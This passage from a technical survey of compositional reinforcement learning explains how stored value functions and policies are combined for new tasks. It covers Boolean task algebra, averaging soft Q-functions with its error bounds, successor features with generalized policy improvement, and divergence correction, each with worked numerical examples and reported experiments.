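In the table, the universal and empty entries differ by exactly 10 in every row, which is the penalty for a wrong exit. This suggests that the agent needs to learn only one of the two functions, since it can calculate the other if the final rewards are known and every goal can be reached. In deterministic problems, then, the algebra amounts to learning the best route to every goal, then choosing the best of those that lead to an acceptable goal. With 40 goals, the agent learns only 40 sets of routes, and the trillion tasks come from the number of ways to choose which goals are acceptable.

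Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof compared the two methods in grids with 4, 8 and 16 goals, in the video game, and in two of the environments used for skill machines. The extra base tasks did not improve the final policies in any of these environments. In the grids, the goal-set method had higher returns during training, even when each value function received the same amount of training. In the video game, the original method needed fewer training steps per function, but more in total because it had more functions to train. Composition was also faster with goal sets, because it only copies stored values.

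Skill machines benefit less from the new approach. According to Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof, a later version of that method already trains only two value functions, so the new approach saves time only in composing them.

### Noise can require a policy for every set of goals

When transitions are noisy, the best ways to reach individual goals no longer determine the best way to reach any one of several goals. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof construct a problem with one starting state and one action for every non-empty set of goals. The action for a set leads to each goal in it with equal probability and carries a penalty of 0.5 divided by the square of the set's size. Ending at an acceptable goal earns a reward of 1.

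With two goals, there are three possible tasks and three actions, and each task has a different best action. The actions for goal 1 alone and goal 2 alone cost 0.5 each, and the joint action for both goals costs 0.125. If only goal 1 is acceptable, its own action returns 0.5 and the joint action returns 0.375. If both goals are acceptable, the joint action is best, with a return of 0.875.

The same holds for any number of goals n, so there are 2^n − 1 different optimal actions, which is 7 for three goals and 65,535 for sixteen. A method that stores only a few policies and takes the maximum or a weighted average of their values cannot be optimal for all these tasks.

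Extended Q-functions fail here because they penalize ending at the wrong goal. Suppose the penalty is −2. When the agent aims for goal 1, the joint action yields −0.125 plus either 1 or −2 with equal probability, so its value is −0.625. Its value is the same when the agent aims for goal 2. The composed controller therefore picks a single-goal action even when both goals are acceptable, and receives 0.5 instead of 0.875.

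This is a worst case, and some noisy problems have more structure. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof cite as an exception the method of Infante and colleagues, which needs only one solution per exit. It works because an LMDP controller can change the transition probabilities directly.

They also measured the effect of milder noise in the grids with 4, 8 and 16 goals. Each move could slip into one of the other three directions, with a probability set between 0 and 0.5. The "stay" action, which collects a goal, never slipped, so a slip could delay the agent but, unlike chance in the constructed problem, could not end the episode at the wrong goal. The reward was −0.1 for each step and 2 for an acceptable goal. The agent relearned all the value functions for each slip probability.

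Both methods stayed close to the optimal return at low slip probabilities but fell below it at high ones, where the original algebra fell further. In the grid with 16 goals, the gap between the methods depended on how often a task's logical expression used NOT. At a slip probability of 0.1, the average gap was below 0.04 for every group of tasks. At 0.5, it rose from 0.20 for expressions with the fewest negations to 2.34 for those with the most, although these two groups contained only 5 and 7 observations.

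The likely cause is estimation error. NOT combines three learned functions, so their errors can add up, whereas the goal-set method copies values without doing arithmetic on them. The gap disappeared in the video game, where NOT appeared only once across the five tasks.

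## A robot that stacks blocks while avoiding an obstacle

The Boolean task algebra suits tasks that differ only in which goals they accept. But an arm that stacks blocks near an obstacle can collide with it at any moment, so it has to avoid the obstacle while stacking. Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues studied this kind of AND in *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2018). They argue that it is usually more useful in robotics than Todorov's OR, which would let a robot either reach the target or avoid the obstacle.

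Their rule allows discounting, noisy outcomes and rewards that differ in every state, none of which the OR theorem for soft Q-functions permits. However, the rule is only approximate, with a bound on its error.

### Averaging soft Q-functions

The components come from soft Q-learning, an algorithm that trains a neural network to satisfy the soft Bellman equation. The robot arm's actions are the torques at its joints, which are continuous. Calculating exact Boltzmann probabilities would require integrating over all possible torques, so the algorithm trains a second network to produce actions with approximately these probabilities.

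Suppose that an agent has learned Q₁ and Q₂ for rewards r₁ and r₂, and that the new reward is their average. The rule is to average the Q-functions too:

Q_avg(s, a) = ½ (Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a))

Each component policy π_k is proportional to π̄ exp(Q_k/τ), so the policy for Q_avg is the geometric mean of the two policies, √(π₁π₂), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

For example, an arm can move through the obstacle's position, move over it or stay still. The stacking policy gives these actions probabilities of 0.70, 0.28 and 0.02, and the avoidance policy gives them 0.01, 0.49 and 0.50. The composed policy's probabilities are 0.15, 0.67 and 0.18. It favours moving over the obstacle because that is the only action with a substantial probability under both policies. An equal mixture of the two policies would have a 0.36 chance of moving through the obstacle's position.

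With ten component tasks, there are 1,023 ways to choose which ones to combine. The rule covers all of them with ten learned Q-functions.

### Why the average is too high

For any policy, the value in the new task is the average of its values in the two component tasks. Those values are at most Q₁ and Q₂, respectively, so the true optimal value Q* is at most Q_avg. Q_avg is optimistic because it usually averages the values of two plans that one robot cannot both follow, as in the corridor with two doors.

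The size of the error follows from applying the soft Bellman equation to Q_avg. At a temperature of 1, the resulting value of the next state s′ is

V_avg(s′) = ½ (V₁(s′) + V₂(s′)) + log Σ √(π₁(a′|s′) π₂(a′|s′))

where the sum runs over the next actions a′. This sum is 1 when the policies are identical and smaller otherwise, so its logarithm is never positive. It measures disagreement through the Rényi divergence of order ½,

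D_½(π₁ || π₂) = −2 log Σ √(π₁ π₂)

which in Dvijotham and Todorov's scaling would be twice as large. For the three arm movements above, the sum is 0.55 and ½D_½ is 0.59.

One Bellman update therefore lowers Q_avg by the discount factor γ times the expected value of ½D_½ at the next state. Further updates subtract the disagreement at later states, and the estimate converges to Q*.

How much disagreement lies ahead depends on the optimal policy for the new task, which is unknown. Haarnoja and colleagues therefore assume the worst case and prove

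Q_avg ≥ Q* ≥ Q_avg − C*

where C*(s, a) = γ E[ ½D_½(s′) + max over a′ of C*(s′, a′) ]. This C* is the value of a policy that seeks out the states where the components disagree most. Their lemma uses the full divergence instead of half of it, which gives a valid but looser bound. The version here comes from their proof.

A second bound concerns how well the composed policy performs. Its value is at least Q* − L*, where

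L*(s, a) = γ E[ C*(s′, a′) + L*(s′, a′) ]

and a′ comes from the composed policy. Since L* adds up C* along the way, it counts possible future disagreement many times over. Suppose that ½D_½ is 0.12 in every state and γ is 0.99. Then C* is about 12 and L* is about 1,176. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 100 in total, so the second bound guarantees nothing. Haarnoja and colleagues acknowledge that it is probably quite loose. They use it mainly to argue that the loss should fall as the component policies become more similar.

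### Why near-deterministic policies compose badly

A robot can go to a junction or a platform. At the junction, turning left earns 1 in task 1 and 0 in task 2, turning right earns 0 in task 1 and 1 in task 2, and either turn ends the episode. The platform is worth 0.6 in both tasks. When the new reward is the average of the two tasks' rewards, the junction is worth 0.5, so the platform is better.

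At a temperature of 1 with a uniform reference policy, the junction is worth 0.62 in each component task, so Q_avg overestimates its value by 0.12. The composed policy chooses the platform with probability 0.50, close to the optimal 0.52. At a temperature of 0.1, the component policies are almost deterministic, and the junction is worth 0.93 in each component task. The composed policy then chooses the platform with probability 0.04, although the optimal probability is 0.73.

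Haarnoja and colleagues point out that the divergence between two different deterministic policies is infinite, whereas highly random policies overlap. They conclude that maximum-entropy methods should produce more composable policies. The error in reward units is the divergence multiplied by the temperature, so the infinite divergence overstates the problem when the policies are deterministic because the temperature is low. At the junction, this error approaches 0.5 as the temperature falls to zero, which is still about four times the error at a temperature of 1.

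### Pushing a cylinder in simulation

Haarnoja and colleagues first tested the rule on a simulated arm that pushes a cylinder across a table. Three component tasks specified only the cylinder's x-coordinate (−1, 0 or 1), and a fourth specified only its y-coordinate (−1). Combining the fourth task with each of the others gives three target points. These tasks suit the rule well because a policy for one coordinate can leave the other random.

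They compared soft Q-learning with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) and normalized advantage functions (NAF), which both learn deterministic policies. NAF also restricts the Q-function to be quadratic in the action. The table gives the average final distance between cylinder and target for policies trained directly on each combined task and for policies composed from the components.

| Target | Soft Q-learning: direct | Composed | DDPG: direct | Composed | NAF: direct | Composed |
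|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Bottom middle | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Bottom right | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.43 |

In eight of the nine comparisons, the composed policy was at least as accurate as the one trained directly. Many of the differences are small compared with the reported spreads, which reach 0.17 for soft Q-learning, so the results are better evidence that composition roughly matches direct training than that it outperforms it.

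They also do not confirm that deterministic policies compose badly, since DDPG did about as well as soft Q-learning. This is probably because the rule combines Q-functions, which assign values even to actions that a deterministic policy never takes. A DDPG policy for x = −1 may always push the cylinder to the same y-coordinate, but its Q-function can still assign equally high values to other y-coordinates. The bound does not cover this case directly, because DDPG corresponds to a temperature of zero.

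Extracting a policy from Q_avg took orders of magnitude fewer training steps than learning the combined task from scratch, and it used only data stored while learning the components. Soft Q-learning on the same data, without the component Q-functions, failed to converge in a reasonable time.

### Ten trials on a real arm

The physical test used a Sawyer, a robot arm with seven joints, trained with soft Q-learning to press one Lego block onto another. The arm first succeeded after half an hour, and training converged within two hours. The final policy succeeded in all 20 trials run without an obstacle.

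Haarnoja and colleagues then trained a second policy to avoid an obstacle in a fixed position. They also rewarded this policy for moving the arm toward the target block, but omitted the reward term needed for precise stacking. With the obstacle in place, they ran each policy and their combination ten times. The stacking policy hit the obstacle every time but stacked the blocks in three trials. The avoidance policy brought the block close to its target but never stacked it. The combined policy avoided the obstacle and stacked the blocks in all ten trials.

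Ten trials are enough to show that the combined policy was better than its parts in this set-up. If the stacking and combined policies were equally likely to succeed, a gap as large as 3 successes against 10 would occur only about 0.3% of the time. But ten trials are too few to establish high reliability, because a policy that fails a quarter of the time has about a 6% chance of succeeding ten times in a row.

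The test also provides little evidence about other obstacles. The arm's inputs were its joint angles and velocities, the position of its gripper and estimated forces. None of these gives the obstacle's position, so the avoidance policy could only have learned it during training. Moving the obstacle would probably require training again. The component tasks were also unusually compatible, because both rewards encouraged the arm to approach the target block. The test doesn't show that a geometric mean generally preserves the avoidance policy's safety. In the earlier example, the mean raised the probability of moving through the obstacle from 0.01 to 0.15.

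### The error is itself a control problem

The worst-case bound doesn't show how wrong a particular composition is. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues, 2022) derives this error exactly, for any operation on the rewards and even when outcomes are noisy.

Let F(s, a) be any estimate of the new task's soft Q-function, such as the average, maximum or minimum of the stored ones. Let π_F be its Boltzmann policy and V_F its soft state value. One soft Bellman update changes the estimate by

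Δ(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V_F(s′)] − F(s, a)

where r is the new task's reward. Now write the true solution as Q* = F + K*, where K* is the correction that F needs. Putting this into the soft Bellman equation, and using the fact that π̄ exp(F/τ) = π_F exp(V_F/τ), gives

K*(s, a) = Δ(s, a) + γ E[ τ log Σ π_F(a′|s′) exp(K*(s′, a′)/τ) ]

This is another soft Bellman equation, with Δ as the reward and π_F as the reference policy. The correction is therefore the optimal soft Q-function of a different control problem, and the optimal policy for that problem is also optimal for the new task.

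When F is the average of two Q-functions, the reward Δ is minus the discounted disagreement at the next state. The agent starts from the composed policy and is penalized for entering states where the components disagree. In the junction example at a temperature of 1, the penalty is 0.12 for going to the junction and zero for going to the platform. Adding the correction lowers the junction's value from 0.62 to the correct 0.50. This approach generalizes divergence correction, a method by Jonathan Hunt and others for weighted averages of rewards.

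An agent can learn the correction K* with ordinary soft Q-learning, or from stored data after recalculating the rewards. Adamczyk and colleagues tested this in a spiral maze with two tasks, reaching the left wall and reaching the bottom wall. For the OR of these tasks, the maximum of the stored Q-functions was already close to the optimum, and learning K* converged much faster than learning the new Q-function from scratch.

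### Bounds that need no further learning

Even without solving the correction problem, one can limit its answer. If every reward in a discounted problem lies between a minimum and a maximum, the total lies between those values divided by 1 − γ. Adamczyk, Tiomkin and Kulkarni (2023), in *Leveraging Prior Knowledge in Reinforcement Learning via Double-Sided Bounds*, apply this argument to K* and obtain

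r + γ (E[V_F(s′)] + min Δ/(1 − γ)) ≤ Q* ≤ r + γ (E[V_F(s′)] + max Δ/(1 − γ))

The minimum and maximum are over all states and actions. Computing them requires only one Bellman update of the estimate, whereas finding C* requires solving a separate control problem.

The new upper bound can also improve on Q_avg. Suppose γ is 0.99 and Δ is between −0.12 and −0.10 everywhere. Then Q* is 10 to 12 below Q_avg. The bound from Haarnoja and colleagues would allow any error from 0 to about 12.

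If Δ is zero everywhere, the two bounds are equal and the composition is exact, so exactness can be tested without knowing Q*. The soft-maximum rule gives zero Δ under van Niekerk and colleagues' conditions. Adamczyk and colleagues show that the weights need not sum to 1, which Todorov's theorem never required either. Averaging gives zero Δ only if the component policies agree in every state that can follow an action. A constant nonzero Δ still leaves the policy optimal, because it makes every value wrong by the same amount.

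For some operations, one side of the bound is simpler still. *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, by Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2023), gives conditions under which the composed Q-function is always too high or always too low:

| New reward at each step | What follows for Q* |
|---|---|
| Maximum of the component rewards (OR) | At least the maximum of the Q-functions |
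| Minimum of the component rewards (AND) | At most the minimum of the Q-functions |
| Weighted average, with weights summing to 1 | At most the weighted average of the Q-functions |
| Minus one component's reward (NOT) | At least minus its Q-function |

The OR bound holds because the agent can always follow one of the component policies and receive at least that component's reward in each step. Under AND, whatever policy the agent follows, it can't receive more in any step than it would in either component task. These inequalities still hold when outcomes are noisy and rewards vary everywhere, but the exact formulas for OR and AND fail under those conditions.

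One use of the lower bound is to correct a network while it learns the new task. Adamczyk and colleagues trained networks on an OR task in a six-by-six grid and tried several ways of enforcing the bound. Penalizing violations in the training objective eliminated them fastest. Enforcing the bound only when testing the agent also earned high rewards, but the network's Q-values kept violating it long after performance had levelled off. Either component policy could solve the OR task, so high rewards were easy to obtain and did not show that the network had learned accurate values.

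The two-sided bounds are harder to use on a robot, because nobody can check Δ for every combination of joint angles and torques. *Boosting Soft Q-Learning by Bounding* (Adamczyk, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2024) replaces the true extremes of Δ with the smallest and largest values in a sample and adds an error margin ε. For sufficiently smooth problems, the resulting bounds hold with high probability. But the number of samples needed grows in proportion to (1/ε)^d, where d is the number of dimensions of the states and actions together. A seven-joint arm has at least 21 dimensions (seven angles, seven velocities and seven torques), so ε = 0.1 would require about 10²¹ samples, ignoring constant factors.

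In practice, Adamczyk and colleagues use a small batch of recent experience and accept that the bounds may be wrong. Their main experiments are in mazes, where the agent stores its Q-values in a table. There they apply the exact bounds to the agent's current estimates rather than to a composition. Restricting updates to the permitted range sped up learning across random mazes and learning rates. This supports using the bounds in training, but it does not test whether they can certify a composed robot controller.

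### When there is no later disagreement

The error in averaging comes entirely from later steps, so it disappears when only the immediate reward counts. *Lever* (2026) describes a system for reusing stored policies without further training, and its main experiments rely on this case. They set the discount factor to zero, so a weighted sum of stored Q-values gives the new task's Q-values exactly, but the controller cannot plan beyond the immediate reward.

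The rule is also exact when the whole task is a single choice. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) combines language models tuned from the same reference model for different rewards. If a complete response counts as one action and each model is optimal for its reward, a weighted product of the models' probabilities is optimal for the correspondingly weighted sum of rewards.

Language models, however, generate text one token, or short piece of text, at a time. Sampling from the exact product would require summing over all possible responses, so Hamidieh and colleagues apply the product rule separately to each token. With two equally weighted models, the number that rescales each token's probabilities is Σ √(π₁π₂), the sum that measures disagreement in Haarnoja and colleagues' bound. Like Q_avg, the token-by-token rule ignores how much the models will disagree later in the response.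 The rule still gives the exact distribution if the product of these numbers is the same for every complete response.

Before generating text, Hamidieh and colleagues also calculate a coverage score. They fit the new reward to the stored models' log-probabilities, measured relative to the reference model, on a small set of responses and check the fit on other responses. A low score suggests that the stored models cannot represent the new reward well. Even with a high score, combining the models token by token can cause errors, because the fit uses complete responses.

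## Successor features and generalized policy improvement

Averaging Q-functions overestimates the value of a new task because each Q-function is calculated for an agent that goes on to pursue that function's own task. Another way to reuse controllers is to evaluate how well each stored policy would do, unchanged, on the new task. Successor features make this evaluation possible with little computation, and generalized policy improvement (GPI) uses the results to construct a new policy.

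### Evaluating a stored policy on a new task

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that every task's reward is a weighted sum of features:

r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′) · w

The features φ describe what happens in a transition, such as picking up a certain kind of object. The weights w give the value of each feature in the current task. The tasks share features and dynamics and differ only in w.

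The successor features of a policy π are the discounted feature totals it can expect to meet after action a in state s:

ψ(s, a) = E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …]

Because the reward is linear in the features, the policy's value on task w is a dot product, Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w.

Barreto, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours*, illustrate this with a commute. One route to the office has a length of 4 and passes a café that scores 3 for coffee and 5 for food. An agent that is late and has already eaten might use weights of −1.5 for distance, 1 for coffee and 0 for food, which gives the route a value of −3. When the agent is hungry, the weight on food rises to 1, and the agent can compute the route's new value of 2 without any new learning or planning.

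Successor features satisfy a Bellman equation in which the features replace the reward, so an agent can learn them with the usual algorithms for value functions. They generalize Peter Dayan's successor representation of 1993, which predicts how often a policy will visit each state. If the weights for a new task are unknown, the agent can estimate them by regression from the rewards it observes. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2018) shows that an agent that isn't given features can use the rewards of its training tasks instead. Each successor feature is then the Q-value of one task's policy under another task's reward.

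### Acting on the best stored value

Let Q_i(s, a) be the value of stored policy π_i on the new task. In each state, GPI chooses the action with the highest value under any stored policy:

π(s) = argmax over a of max over i of Q_i(s, a)

The agent repeats this choice at every step, so it can switch between policies. The GPI theorem guarantees that the new policy's value is at least max Q_i(s, a) for every state and action, so it does at least as well as every stored policy from every starting state.

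To prove this, write Q_max(s, a) for the highest of the stored values. One Bellman update under the GPI policy replaces Q_max(s, a) with

r(s, a) + γ E[max over a′ of Q_max(s′, a′)]

because the GPI policy picks the best action under Q_max in the next state. This quantity is at least r(s, a) + γ E[Q_i(s′, π_i(s′))], which equals Q_i(s, a), for every i. The update therefore cannot lower Q_max anywhere. Further updates cannot lower it either, and they converge to the GPI policy's true value.

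The proof allows noisy outcomes, and the stored policies need not be optimal for any task. If the stored values are wrong by up to ε, the guarantee weakens by 2ε/(1 − γ).

Barreto and colleagues tested the method in a simulated building with four rooms and 12 objects of three kinds. The agent picked up objects on its way to a goal, and the reward for each kind changed every 20,000 steps. Over 250 tasks, the average return was more than double that of probabilistic policy reuse, an earlier method that also draws on old policies. The return of probabilistic policy reuse was about twice that of Q-learning. In a second test, a simulated two-joint arm trained on four target positions also improved at reaching eight others. The features included the distances to all 12 targets.

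### Where GPI falls short

The stored values are computed as if a stored policy takes over after one step, so GPI can miss plans that depart from every stored policy for more than one step. Suppose the platform in the earlier robot example is at the top of a ramp. From the start, the robot can go to the junction or the ramp. From the ramp, it can climb to the platform or cross to the junction. Turning left at the junction earns 1 in task 1 only, turning right earns 1 in task 2 only, and climbing to the platform earns 0.6 in both. All three of these actions end the episode, and γ is 0.9.

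Both tasks' optimal policies go straight to the junction. They would also cross to the junction from the ramp, because 0.9 × 1 is more than 0.6. The new reward is the average of the two tasks' rewards, so w = (0.5, 0.5). At the start, policy 1 has successor features of (0.9, 0) for the junction and (0.81, 0) for the ramp, which gives values of 0.45 and 0.405. Policy 2 gives the same values. GPI therefore goes to the junction and earns 0.45, although going up the ramp and climbing would earn 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54.

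The GPI policy would climb if it started on the ramp, where 0.6 is greater than 0.45, so evaluating this policy and adding it to the library would reveal the better plan. But doing so is a round of ordinary policy improvement, and the agent would have to learn new successor features for the GPI policy.

The commute example has the same limitation. An agent that cares about both coffee and food does best by visiting two cafés, but GPI finds this route only if a stored route already links them. In a grid of coffee and food items, Barreto and colleagues trained one policy to seek coffee and another to seek food. GPI could immediately seek coffee while avoiding food, which neither policy had learned to do. Q-learning trained on that task eventually outperformed GPI.

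Barreto and colleagues also limit how far GPI can fall below the optimum. If stored policy j is optimal for weights w_j, then for every state and action

Q* − Q_GPI ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max min over j of ‖w − w_j‖ + ε)

where φ_max is the length of the longest feature vector. The factor of 2 arises because a change of at most δ in each step's reward can alter a discounted total by up to δ/(1 − γ). The optimal value may be that much higher in the new task than in the stored one, and the stored policy may earn that much less.

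The bound expresses the idea that an agent should do well on a task close to one it has solved, but it can be very loose. In the ramp example it allows a loss of 14.1, although no policy can earn more than 1 and the actual loss is 0.09. Barreto and colleagues extend the bound to rewards that are not weighted sums of the features by adding the largest error in a linear approximation of the reward.

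### What GPI gains and loses against superposition

LMDP superposition requires tasks that differ only in their final costs and a controller that can set the transition probabilities. GPI works even when tasks have different rewards in every state, and it allows noisy outcomes and discounting.

The difference matters in van Niekerk and colleagues' counterexample, where taking the maximum of the tasks' own Q-functions fails to select the action that leads to a purple or a blue goal with equal probability. That action's successor features are (0.5, 0.5). When both goals earn 1, the dot product with the reward weights (1, 1) gives the correct value of 1, and GPI chooses that action.

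However, GPI guarantees only a policy at least as good as any in the library, whereas superposition produces the new task's optimal controller. GPI also requires more foresight in training, because successor features must include every feature that a later task's reward might depend on. A desirability function can be learned without knowing other tasks' rewards.

### Libraries that cover every linear task

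GPI is optimal whenever the library contains an optimal policy for the new task, because it does at least as well as every stored policy. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2022) therefore builds a convex coverage set, a library with an optimal policy for every choice of non-negative weights that sum to 1. A designer can still penalize something, such as elapsed time, by including a feature with negative values.

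Their algorithm, SFOLS, first trains on the tasks that reward a single feature, which for the robot are tasks 1 and 2. When task 1 has weight w and task 2 has weight 1 − w, the resulting policies earn 0.9w and 0.9(1 − w). These two lines cross at w = 0.5. The gap between the best stored policy and the optimum is always largest at such a crossing, called a corner weight, so SFOLS trains there next. It finds the climbing policy, which earns 0.54 at every weight. Adding this policy creates corners at 0.4 and 0.6. Training at these corners brings no improvement, so the library is complete with three policies after five rounds of training.

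Once the library is complete, choosing its best policy at the start would work as well as GPI, but GPI is more useful while the library is still growing. In Deep Sea Treasure, a benchmark in which a submarine trades a treasure's value against the time needed to reach it, GPI reproduced every policy in the coverage set from only three learned policies. In a robot-arm task with four targets, SFOLS solved the problem after five rounds, and the competing methods had not matched it after three times as many rounds.

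The library can become large because the number of policies in a coverage set often grows exponentially with the number of features, as Alegre, Barreto and colleagues (2025) note in *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard*. They reduce this number with the option keyboard, a 2019 method in which a learned meta-policy chooses new weights in each state and the agent applies GPI as if those were the task's weights.

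The robot's two original policies are enough if the weights are suitable. At the start, the meta-policy can put equal negative weights on both features. Every stored plan then has a negative value, and the ramp is better than the junction because it delays the loss. Once the robot is on the ramp, positive weights make it climb.

The 2025 algorithm adds a base policy only when some task has optimal actions that no choice of weights can produce. Alegre and colleagues prove that it ends with no more base policies than the coverage set contains and is optimal for every linear task. It can also represent optimal policies for some nonlinear tasks, provided that those policies switch between policies in the coverage set. The proofs assume that training the meta-policy succeeds, and this training requires additional experience.

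The experiments used half the training budget to train the meta-policy. In a simulated mining task with three features, two or three base policies were enough for nearly optimal performance. When a simulated arm moved a block among possible target locations, the advantage over SFOLS grew as the number of features rose from two to eight.

### Changed dynamics and learned features

Other recent work relaxes the remaining assumptions. *Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a finite set of feature values and predicts the discounted number of times each will occur. The reward can then be any function of the feature, but each value needs a separate prediction. *Successor Features for Transfer in Alternating Markov Games* (2025) extends GPI to two-player games and bounds the loss by the largest difference between the tasks' rewards.

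*Robust Successor Features* (2026) allows the dynamics to change between tasks along with the rewards. Its bound has terms for the distance between the reward weights, the distance between the transition probabilities, and the approximation error. A fourth term arises because the calculation uses the new dynamics only for the first transition and stored predictions after that. This term depends on the stored task whose dynamics are furthest from the new ones, so adding a very different task to the library can weaken the guarantee.

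Zero-shot methods aim to produce a policy for a new reward without further training. Universal successor features do this for every reward that is a weighted sum of a set of base features, but those features must first be chosen. Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, derives the features with the best expected performance on three kinds of task: reaching a random goal, collecting dense random rewards and collecting rewards scattered over a few states. The same features are best for all three, even though the task rewards need not be weighted sums of these features. The result assumes a heavy penalty for departing from a reference policy, so it applies when the new policy stays close to that reference.

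### GPI for entropy-regularized policies

Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2019), in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, bring GPI and the averaging rule into the same framework. They reward the agent for keeping its policy random, which amounts to using a uniform reference policy. They add the future entropy bonus to every component of the successor features. The new task's weights sum to 1, so the dot product includes the bonus exactly once.

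Their GPI policy replaces the hard choice of action with Boltzmann probabilities:

π(a|s) ∝ exp(max over i of Q_i(s, a)/τ)

Here Q_i is the soft value of stored policy π_i on the new task. Hunt and colleagues prove that the new policy's soft value is again at least as high as that of every stored policy. In the proof, one update of Q_max under the new policy equals one update under π_i plus γτ times the expected KL divergence of π_i from the new policy at the next state, which is never negative. The update under π_i gives at least Q_i, so the update under the new policy does too. Repeating the update under the new policy gives the theorem.

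GPI therefore chooses actions using values that are too low, because it calculates them as if the agent will follow only one stored policy, whereas averaging uses values that are too high.

### The divergence-correction theorem

Suppose that the new reward is br₁ + (1 − b)r₂, for some b between 0 and 1, and that π₁ and π₂ are the optimal policies for the two tasks. Hunt and colleagues prove that the new task's optimal soft Q-function is exactly

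Q*(s, a) = bQ₁(s, a) + (1 − b)Q₂(s, a) − C(s, a)

where Q₁ and Q₂ are the optimal soft Q-functions for the tasks' own rewards, and the correction C satisfies

C(s, a) = −γτ E[log Σ π₁(a′|s′)^b π₂(a′|s′)^(1−b) exp(−C(s′, a′)/τ)]

with the sum over the next actions a′. The proof applies soft Bellman updates repeatedly, starting from the weighted average of Q₁ and Q₂. As under the averaging rule, the first update subtracts the policies' discounted disagreement at the next state, now measured by −τ log Σ π₁^b π₂^(1−b). Every later update has the same form, with the previous correction inside the exponential. Soft Bellman updates converge to Q*, so the corrections converge to C.

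Haarnoja and colleagues' worst-case bound assumes that the agent will seek out disagreement between the composed policies. In the exact correction, the factor exp(−C/τ) gives little weight to actions that lead to disagreement, so the agent loses little if it can avoid them.

In the ramp example, with a temperature of 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, both component policies cross from the ramp to the junction with probability 0.91. They are identical on the ramp and differ only at the junction. The average assigns 0.84 to the junction and 0.70 to the ramp, so the composed policy chooses the ramp with probability 0.20.

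The correction is 0.39 for the junction but 0.20 for the ramp, because the robot can still climb from the ramp. It lowers the junction's value to 0.45 and the ramp's to 0.50, which raises the probability of choosing the ramp to the optimal 0.61. Entropy-regularized GPI would choose the ramp with probability 0.36.

### Left-right, left-up and tricky tasks

Hunt and colleagues first compared the methods in an 8-by-8 grid where the agent moves diagonally. They gave equal weight to two component tasks in each test and calculated every quantity exactly.

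In the left-right test, one task rewards the left side of the grid and the other rewards the right. The agent cannot be on both sides, so it should commit to one. GPI did well because the best policy resembles a stored one. Averaging did badly because the two policies' preferences cancelled out, so the agent had no clear direction.

In the left-up test, the two goals are compatible. A policy for going left gains little by choosing up-left over down-left, and a policy for going up gains little by choosing up-left over up-right. Averaging the Q-functions multiplies the policies' probabilities, which favours up-left, the one move that serves both tasks. The resulting policy was close to optimal even far from the rewards. GPI did not consistently pursue both goals, because each of its values was calculated as if the agent would go on to follow a policy for only one of them.

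The third test, which Hunt and colleagues call "tricky", has the same structure as the ramp example. Each task has a reward of 1 near one corner, but in different places. Both tasks also have a reward of 0.75 in the same place in the opposite corner. With equal weights, the separate rewards are worth 0.5 each and the shared reward 0.75, so the agent should head for the shared one. Both component policies favor the first corner, and neither averaging nor GPI produced the better plan. Divergence correction was optimal in all three tests.

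### A point mass, a manipulator and an ant

The remaining experiments used continuous actions, where the agent has to learn the correction with a neural network. To draw actions from a composed policy, Haarnoja and colleagues trained a new network for each combination. Hunt and colleagues avoided this by approximating each component policy with a learned mixture of Gaussians. Products of these mixtures are easy to calculate, so the agent can draw candidate actions for a new combination from the mixtures and their product, then reweight them using the new Q-values.

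All the methods used the same component policies and stored experience. Hunt and colleagues also trained a "conditional" Q-function, which takes the weight b as an extra input and learns the combined tasks directly.

The main tests were versions of the tricky task. A point mass that started in the centre reached the shared reward only with divergence correction or the conditional Q-function. Both component policies tended to move it left and down, and the correction lowered the value of those moves enough to send it the other way. A simulated arm with five controlled joints gave similar results. Averaging and GPI mostly moved the arm to a target for only one task, while the other two methods moved it towards the shared target. Divergence correction had the highest returns.

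GPI also succeeded with a jumping ball and a four-legged "ant". The ant almost always reached the shared reward under GPI and divergence correction, but not under averaging or the conditional Q-function. GPI's results depended noticeably on the temperature, which may explain why it succeeded with these bodies and failed with the others. In a separate test where the ant's two tasks had no shared reward, GPI and divergence correction did well, but averaging left the ant between the two goals.

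The experiments are small, with five training runs for most tasks and three for the jumping ball. For the arm and the ball, Hunt and colleagues also had to train an extra policy to reach the shared target so that the stored experience would include it. They used this policy only to collect data, but training it required knowing where the best solution lay. An agent cannot learn an accurate correction for places it has never visited, and the component policies may not lead it there.

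### The price of the correction

Divergence correction requires learning a function of the state, the action and the weight b for each pair of tasks, so ten tasks require 45 functions. The theorem extends to combinations of three or more tasks, but the correction then depends on all their weights and becomes harder to learn. Hunt and colleagues suggest that GPI may be more practical for combining many policies. Unlike successor features and the conditional Q-function, however, divergence correction does not require the agent to observe every task's reward during training.

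They also tried a version that needs less computation. It learns the correction only for equal weights and multiplies it by 4b(1 − b) for other values of b. At b = 0.25, for example, it uses three-quarters of the learned correction. This scaling is exact if the two policies are Gaussian with equal variances and the correction does not depend on the action. Neither condition holds in general, but the scaled correction did almost as well as the full one on every continuous task except the point mass, where it was sometimes too large and made good actions look bad. Using the GPI value as a lower limit on the corrected value restored most of the performance.

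## Language models tuned from the same reference model

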